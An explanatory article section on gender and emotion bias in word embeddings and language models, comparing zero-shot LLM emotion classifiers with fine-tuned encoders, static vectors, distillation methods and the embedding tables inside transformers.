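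After the change, crowd workers judged 6 per cent of the top 150 analogies to be stereotyped, down from 19 per cent. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Accuracy on a standard analogy test stayed at 57.0 per cent. The stereotype test was easy to pass, though, because it used word pairs found along the direction between "she" and "he", almost the same direction the method had removed.

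Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg objected in 2019 that methods of this kind hide the bias without removing it. According to a summary by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, words keep the same clusters of nearest neighbours after the change. To see why, suppose the first number in each vector represents the gender direction, the second medicine, and the third a mixture of contexts more common around women, such as care and the home.

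| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.48, 0.60, 0.64) | (0, 0.68, 0.73) |
| surgeon | (−0.48, 0.60, −0.64) | (0, 0.68, −0.73) |

Both words now have a value of zero in the gender direction, so each is equally close to "she" and "he". But the third number still separates them, and would also separate "receptionist" from "captain", so a classifier can learn the stereotype from it. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this problem indirect bias. In the original vectors, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67 per cent of its similarity to "softball" to gender. Their method moved "receptionist" down the list of words close to "softball", but they had no way to measure how much indirect bias remained.

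Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues avoided debiasing methods that leave the clusters unchanged and used two that do change them. They still found no reliable link between a lower WEAT score and a fairer application, so superficial bias removal is only part of the problem.

Speer suggests changing the output instead, for example by training a classifier to assign no sentiment to names and groups of people, or by having a person review the word scores and set the wrong ones to zero. An emotion system that replaced every name with the same marker would pass the part of the Equity Evaluation Corpus that uses names. It could still score "my sister" and "my brother" differently, and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn that bias also enters through other words typical of a group.

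### BERT-like models and large language models

Contextual embeddings could reduce the problem because a name's vector depends on the sentence, so the vector for "Latoya" in a cheerful text need not resemble the one in a crime report. But the networks that compute these embeddings learn from the same kinds of text. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues cite four studies from 2019 and 2020 that found bias in contextual models.

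Bias is also harder to measure in these models than in a list of word vectors. Katô and Miyao describe a 2022 study by Cao and colleagues that compared internal measures of bias with the behaviour of applications for 19 pre-trained language models. None of the models had been debiased, so the study could not show whether reducing the internal measure makes an application fairer. In the same year, Orgad and colleagues proposed another internal measure, which predicted bias in applications to some degree, but they tested it only for gender bias.

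The most direct evidence of emotion bias in large language models comes from *Angry Men, Sad Women* (2024), by Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues. They instructed five models to take the role of a woman or a man and name the emotion they would feel in a given situation, such as a serious argument with someone dear to them. All five followed gender stereotypes, naming sadness more often for women and anger more often for men.

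The experiment's instruction draws attention to gender, which may encourage a stereotyped answer, whereas the Equity Evaluation Corpus, used in the 2018 test, changes one word and asks for the intensity of an emotion. A model could attribute more anger to men in an imagined argument and still score "My sister feels furious" and "My brother feels furious" the same. Many texts, however, describe an event without naming the feeling. A system then has to infer the emotion from the event, much as the five models did, and if the text reveals the writer's gender, the same stereotypes could affect its answer.

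## 2023 to 2026: large language models, and what word vectors are still used for

Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 are transformers, usually with billions of weights, trained to continue text and follow written instructions. Anyone can ask one to name the emotion in a message without first training a classifier, an approach called zero-shot classification. Emotion researchers had adopted word vectors to make the most of a few labelled examples, but zero-shot classification doesn't require any labelled examples.

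### Zero-shot systems against fine-tuned encoders

In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) tested such systems on ten sets of social-media texts in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. They kept only texts labelled with exactly one of four emotions (joy, sadness, anger or fear), which left 12,633 for testing.

Two of their five zero-shot systems are general language models: GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.5-2B, a small downloadable model with two billion weights. The other three, Jev, OpenAI Decisions (which runs on GPT-6 Luna) and the small Strands Decider 2B, are decision models. A decision model takes a question with a closed list of answers and returns a probability for each answer. Most of these products appeared in September and October 2026. All five systems received the same question in Italian, in four wordings, with a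 short description of each emotion.

The competitors were two multilingual text encoders, XLM-EMO and one from the company tabularisai, both already trained on emotion. Piccolo and colleagues fine-tuned each on every data set in turn, then tested it on that data set and on the others. (They left the 2018 competition's tweets out of the tests of XLM-EMO, which had seen them in training.) These are the macro-F1 scores for two zero-shot systems and the tabularisai encoder:

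| Data set | Training texts | Jev | GPT-6 Luna | Encoder tuned on the same data | Encoder tuned on other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIGHTER, German | 1,388 | 0.845 | 0.854 | 0.712 | 0.560 |
| EMit, Italian | 1,432 | 0.765 | 0.821 | 0.809 | 0.611 |
| EmoEvent, English | 1,995 | 0.783 | 0.789 | 0.764 | 0.623 |
| EmoEvent, Spanish | 2,569 | 0.817 | 0.796 | 0.820 | 0.678 |
| GoEmotions, English | 24,802 | 0.598 | 0.563 | 0.778 | 0.517 |
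| MultiEmotions-It, Italian | 1,305 | 0.639 | 0.589 | 0.575 | 0.478 |
| 2018 competition, English | 4,257 | 0.798 | 0.784 | 0.797 | 0.632 |
| 2018 competition, Spanish | 2,368 | 0.847 | 0.838 | 0.816 | 0.610 |
| Universal Joy, German | 3,532 | 0.486 | 0.502 | 0.512 | 0.408 |
| Universal Joy, French | 3,800 | 0.502 | 0.529 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| Average | | 0.708 | 0.706 | 0.717 | 0.553 |

OpenAI Decisions averaged 0.707, so the three best zero-shot systems were about one point behind the encoder tuned on the same data. That gap is not statistically significant, but the experiment doesn't show that the two approaches are equally good. The 90 per cent confidence interval for Jev runs from 4.0 points behind the tabularisai encoder to 0.7 ahead, and against XLM-EMO it reaches 4.9 points behind. Showing that the difference is under two points would take test sets at least four times as large, even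 if the true difference were zero.

The three zero-shot systems beat encoders fine-tuned on a different data set by about 15 points (tabularisai) and 8 points (XLM-EMO). The lead over XLM-EMO is less certain to hold on new data. XLM-EMO averaged 0.616 as downloaded, slightly better than its 0.596 after fine-tuning on a different data set. The zero-shot systems led the downloaded version by about six points.

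Results vary widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On GoEmotions, fine-tuning won by 17 to 22 points, but on the German BRIGHTER texts the best zero-shot systems won by 13 to 16. The amount of training data may explain some of this, since GoEmotions has by far the most. However, the two Italian sets are about as small as BRIGHTER and show no significant advantage for either approach.

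Another likely cause is how GoEmotions defines joy. Piccolo and colleagues used the official conversion to Ekman's emotions, which counts many positive labels, including approval, as joy. A comment approving of somebody's outrage can therefore count as joyful. Jev classified 306 of the 2,034 joy texts as anger, compared with 126 for the fine-tuned encoder. A classifier can learn this convention from labelled examples, but a zero-shot system must rely on the ordinary meaning of "joy" and a short description.

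The scores of the three leading models varied by only about one point across the four wordings of the question. Qwen3.5-2B's scores varied by seven points on average, and on one Italian set its best and worst wordings were 31 points apart. It also chose the first emotion on the list about a third of the time, where a quarter would be expected.

Assigning each text one of four emotions is easier than choosing from the 28 labels of the full GoEmotions set. Piccolo and colleagues also could not rule out that the language models had been trained on these public test texts, which would inflate the zero-shot scores.

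### Emotion detection in 32 languages

The BRIGHTER texts come from the 2025 competition run by Muhammad and colleagues, which covered 32 languages and drew more than 700 participants. Most of the top teams fine-tuned or prompted large language models. Team Pai, which came first in 20 of the main track's 28 languages, combined the outputs of ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral.

In another track, teams could use labelled data only from languages other than the one tested. Comparing the best scores in the two tracks gives a rough idea of how much labelled examples in the tested language still help. The last column shows the organisers' baseline, a RoBERTa model (a successor of BERT) fine-tuned on labelled data in the tested language.

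| Language | Training texts | Best macro-F1 with these texts | Best without them | RoBERTa baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 2,556 | 0.926 | 0.919 | 0.855 |
| English | 2,768 | 0.823 | 0.797 | 0.708 |
| Hausa | 2,145 | 0.751 | 0.709 | 0.596 |
| Oromo | 3,442 | 0.616 | 0.542 | 0.126 |
| Yoruba | 2,992 | 0.461 | 0.360 | 0.092 |
| Swahili | 3,307 | 0.386 | 0.381 | 0.227 |
| Emakhuwa | 1,551 | 0.325 | 0.210 | 0.121 |

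Different teams entered the two tracks, so small differences between them mean little. Labelled training data in the language being tested added less than three points for Hindi and English, and ten or more for Yoruba and Emakhuwa. In Oromo, Yoruba and Emakhuwa, the baseline did worse than a program that always gives the same answer.

### What remains of the shortage

Word vectors eased the shortage of labelled text because they could be trained on unlabelled text. Large language models learn much more from such text, including what the names of the emotions mean. Someone who wants to sort English messages into four emotions no longer has to label a training set. They still need a smaller labelled set to check the results, and a large one is useful if the categories follow a special convention, as in GoEmotions.

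Some languages now probably lack enough ordinary text, rather than labelled text. Swahili had more labelled training texts than English in the 2025 competition, yet the best score for Swahili was less than half the best score for English. The sources and the mix of emotions differ between languages, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but Muhammad and colleagues also found that language models did consistently better in languages with many resources. Word vectors don't solve this problem, because they also need large amounts of text.

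### How much emotion do modern encoders contain?

A cheaper alternative to asking a language model is to compute a vector for each text with a frozen pre-trained encoder and train a small classifier on the vectors. The same approach made word2vec popular, but the encoders are now better. In *A Comparative Study on Affective Cues in Text Embeddings*, Ciani, Schweiger and colleagues (2026) measured how much emotional information twelve such encoders contain. They used a lexicon of about 55,000 words and phrases rated for valence, arousal and dominance, another of almost 6,000 words rated for the intensity of Plutchik's eight emotions, and the GoEmotions comments.

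Lexicons are a problem for such tests because they contain closely related words. If "pleasure" is in the training data and "pleasurable" in the test data, a predictor can score well just by copying the rating of the nearest word. Ciani and colleagues therefore used the dictionary database WordNet to link words with related meanings, grouped them with a clustering algorithm, and assigned each group whole to either training or testing. Earlier tests that split their words at random probably overestimated what the vectors contain.

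They report the share of variation in the ratings that the predictions explain:

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*x* − *y*)² / Σ(*x* − x̄)²,

where *x* are the human ratings, *y* the predictions and x̄ the average rating. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Unlike Pearson correlation, it penalises errors of scale. The earlier predictions of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for intensities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have a correlation of 1 but an *R*² of only 0.56.

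The best result on valence, arousal and dominance was 0.677, from a small neural network trained on vectors from KaLM Embedding v2, an encoder with 12 billion weights. Replacing the network with a weighted sum gave 0.637, so most of the emotional information lies along straight directions in the vectors, as it appeared to in GloVe. On the eight emotion intensities, the best *R*² was 0.540. On GoEmotions with seven labels, the best macro-F1 was 0.600, below the 0.64 that fine-tuned BERT reached in 2020.

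None of the twelve encoders was static, so the study does not measure how much better they are than GloVe or fastText. The closest comparison is with *Guilt by Association*, where predictions from GloVe correlated at 0.705 with human ratings of emotion intensity. The square of a correlation is an upper limit for *R*², so the *R*² of those predictions was at most 0.50. This is close to 0.540, but the two figures are not directly comparable because *Guilt by Association* did not ask its models to predict all eight intensities of every word. Testing GloVe on Ciani's split would allow a direct comparison.

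### Recent papers that still use static vectors

GloVe and fastText continue to appear in new emotion studies, often as a baseline. For *Emotion classification using advanced neural networks on sentence-level data*, Ruangkanjanases and Hariguna (2025) trained networks on a collection of 422,746 texts with six emotions:

| Network and vectors | F1, per cent | Training time, minutes |
|---|---|---|
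| BiLSTM, frozen GloVe | 93.15 | 9 |
| BiLSTM, frozen fastText | 93.05 | 10.5 |
| Bidirectional GRU, vectors learned from the labelled texts | 93.40 | 8 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 94.05 | 32.5 |

With so many labels, pre-trained vectors had no visible advantage over vectors learned from scratch, although the type of network also changed between those rows. All four systems scored within one point of each other, which suggests that most of these texts are easy to classify from their words alone. The figures need some caution because the table of BERT's errors lists about 15,000 test texts expressing disgust, but the whole collection has only 9,679.

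Small transformers are often stronger rivals to static vectors than large ones are. In *CMHL*, Elgabry, Hamdi and Shaban (2026) fine-tuned a RoBERTa with 125 million weights to predict the emotion, valence and intensity of a text together. They used a fixed rule to derive the valence and intensity labels from the emotion label, so nobody had to annotate them. Training also penalised contradictory predictions, such as high probabilities for both joy and anger. The model scored an F1 of 93.75 per cent on a common set of texts with six emotions. Rival systems scored 86.13 to 93.2 per cent, and they included fine-tuned language models with seven billion weights, 56 times as many.

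### Speed and cost

Static vectors still take far less computation than the alternatives. BERT-base multiplies each token's vector by matrices that hold about 85 million weights in total, so a message of 20 tokens takes about 1.7 billion multiplications. Averaging 20 static vectors of 300 numbers takes about 6,000 additions, nearly 300,000 times fewer operations. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Static Word Embeddings for Turkish* (Sarıtaş, Öz and Güngör, 2024) cites a published estimate that static vectors typically take tens of millions of times less computation, which makes sense if looking up a vector counts as a single operation.

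The difference in price is often too small to matter. Piccolo and colleagues put each commercial system at about $20 per million messages, though they could not verify two of the three list prices. Delay can matter more. Including network time, the median response took 1,107 milliseconds with GPT-6 Luna and about 220 to 230 with the two commercial decision models. Strands Decider 2B took 65 milliseconds, but it needs a graphics processor.

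Static vectors therefore make most sense where a program has to run on an ordinary processor with little memory, work offline, or process a very large number of texts. At two cents per thousand messages, a service that classifies 100 million messages a day would pay $2,000 a day. *StaRSE* (2026), a paper on Russian sentence embeddings, similarly attributes the continued use of static models to processor speed, memory, the cost of indexing and a lack of suitable hardware.

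### GloVe retrained

The GloVe vectors that Carlson and colleagues retrained include recent slang such as "brainrot" and "situationship". The set trained on Wikipedia and newswire is less current than its 2024 label suggests. News articles from 1994 to 2010 make up about 74 per cent of its text, because the researchers included them twice to balance the growth of Wikipedia. The set trained on Dolma is closer to everyday language, because nearly a third of its text comes from Reddit and most of the rest from web pages.

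The new Wikipedia and newswire vectors score about the same as the old ones on analogies, with 71.8 per cent against 71.7 at 300 dimensions. They are slightly better at recognising names in 2023 English-language news from outside the United States, where F1 rose from 84.5 to 84.9 per cent. The Dolma vectors reached 86.2 per cent, though some of their gain may come from the much larger amount of training text and not from its date.

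The new vectors still have trouble with opposites. On SimLex-999, a test of word similarity, the correlation with human judgements fell from 0.371 for the old vectors to 0.338 for the new ones and 0.270 for the Dolma set. The Dolma vectors' ten largest errors were all pairs of opposites, such as "agree" and "argue", whose vectors were too similar. Carlson and colleagues did not test emotion detection, but training on more and newer text evidently does not separate words like "happy" and "sad".

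### Static vectors made from transformers

Another way to get better static vectors is to extract them from a contextual model, which is called distillation. The contextual model, called the teacher, runs only to build the table of vectors. After that, a program only has to look up the vectors and average them, as with GloVe.

The simplest method collects many sentences that contain a word, computes the word's contextual vector in each, and stores the average. If *h*(*w*, *s*) is the vector of word *w* in sentence *s*, the stored vector is

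*v*(*w*) = (1/*m*) Σₛ *h*(*w*, *s*), summed over *m* sentences.

This brings back the blending of meanings, since "sick" again gets a single vector somewhere between illness and praise.

*Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models* (2021) describes X2Static, which modifies word2vec's CBOW so that each word's static vector has to fit what a contextual model computes from the surrounding text.

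Sarıtaş and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary vectors in Turkish, which builds long words from many suffixes. In their analogy test, a question scores 1 if the right word comes first in the list of nearest words, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on, with 0 if it is not in the top ten.

| Vectors | Verb endings | Noun endings | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, skip-gram | 0.609 | 0.329 | 0.551 |
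| fastText | 0.697 | 0.371 | 0.303 |
| GloVe | 0.549 | 0.144 | 0.460 |
| BERT, averaged over contexts | 0.038 | 0.036 | 0.034 |
| BERT, X2Static | 0.771 | 0.499 | 0.391 |

X2Static was clearly best on grammar, and skip-gram was best on meaning. The teacher had learned from 4.4 billion tokens and the ordinary vectors from 1.4 billion, so some of the gain on grammar may come from the extra text. The scores for averaged BERT vectors are so close to zero that the researchers' averaging method may be at fault. They also tested sentiment, but no specific emotions such as anger.

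Model2Vec, a more recent method, starts from a model trained to produce sentence vectors. It runs a list of words and word pieces through that model once and stores the results, so it needs no collection of example sentences. It then shortens the vectors with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which they differ most. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) includes a Model2Vec table, potion-base-32M, in its comparison. Each vector in the table has 512 numbers. If the name refers to 32 million numbers in total, the file is about 128 MB, roughly a quarter the size of a GloVe table with 400,000 words.

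Distillation can improve the individual vectors, but averaging them still ignores word order, however good the teacher is.

### Measuring how texts use words

For some research, a single vector per word is an advantage. Social scientists often want to know how a word is used across a whole body of text, and a static vector summarises that. Caliskan and colleagues, for example, used static vectors to relate occupation words to the share of women in each job. Sarıtaş and colleagues point out that research on bias and on the structure of the vector space inherently depends on static vectors.

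To study whether newspapers came to associate migration with fear, for example, a researcher could train one set of vectors on articles from the 1990s and another on articles from the 2010s. In each set, the researcher subtracts the cosine similarity of "migration" and "joy" from that of "migration" and "fear". If the difference rises from 0.05 to 0.20, the association with fear has become stronger. The researcher can compare these differences between the two sets, but not the vectors themselves.

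Random variation between training runs can also produce such a change, especially for rare words. Carlson and colleagues describe GloVe-V, a 2024 method that estimates how much uncertainty limited data causes in each GloVe vector. They also used it to set the cutoff for their Wikipedia and newswire set, which includes only words that occur at least 20 times.

A downloaded file of vectors also gives the same result every time, which matters when others need to repeat a measurement. Commercial language models don't guarantee this. The German BRIGHTER test set accidentally contained every text twice, and GPT-6 Luna gave the two copies different emotions in 4.0 per cent of cases. Jev did so in 1.1 per cent, and the other systems never did. Piccolo and colleagues add that providers can change a model without changing its name.

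### The table inside a transformer

Transformers still use static vectors, because their first layer is a table of them with one row for each token. "Sick" therefore starts from the same row in every sentence, and only the later layers adapt it to the context. In RoBERTa-base, the table has 50,265 rows of 768 numbers, or 38.6 million numbers, nearly a third of the model's weights. Unlike word2vec's vectors, these rows are trained together with the other layers.

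Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether the rows themselves carry meaning or are arbitrary labels, with all the meaning added by later layers. They sorted RoBERTa's rows into 200 clusters of similar vectors. They set aside 74, mostly of word fragments and symbols, and found 67 others whose words clearly belong together in meaning, such as body parts, family relations or colours.

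They then checked whether the clusters reflect valence, using human ratings of 8,751 of the tokens on a scale from 1 to 9. Of all the rated tokens, 18 per cent have a rating below 4, but in the cluster around "horrible", "disgusting" and "terrible", the share is 79 per cent. To see whether chance could explain the difference, Grindrod and Grindrod drew 100,000 random groups of the same size from the overall distribution of ratings, and none was nearly as unusual. By this test, 27 of the 200 clusters are sensitive to valence.

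Words of praise such as "incredible" and "fantastic" are in a different cluster from "horrible", so the table separates favourable from unfavourable adjectives. But the most central words in another cluster are "frustration", "sadness", "anxiety", "turmoil" and "excitement". As in GloVe, a pleasant feeling is grouped with unpleasant ones, and the layers above have to distinguish them.
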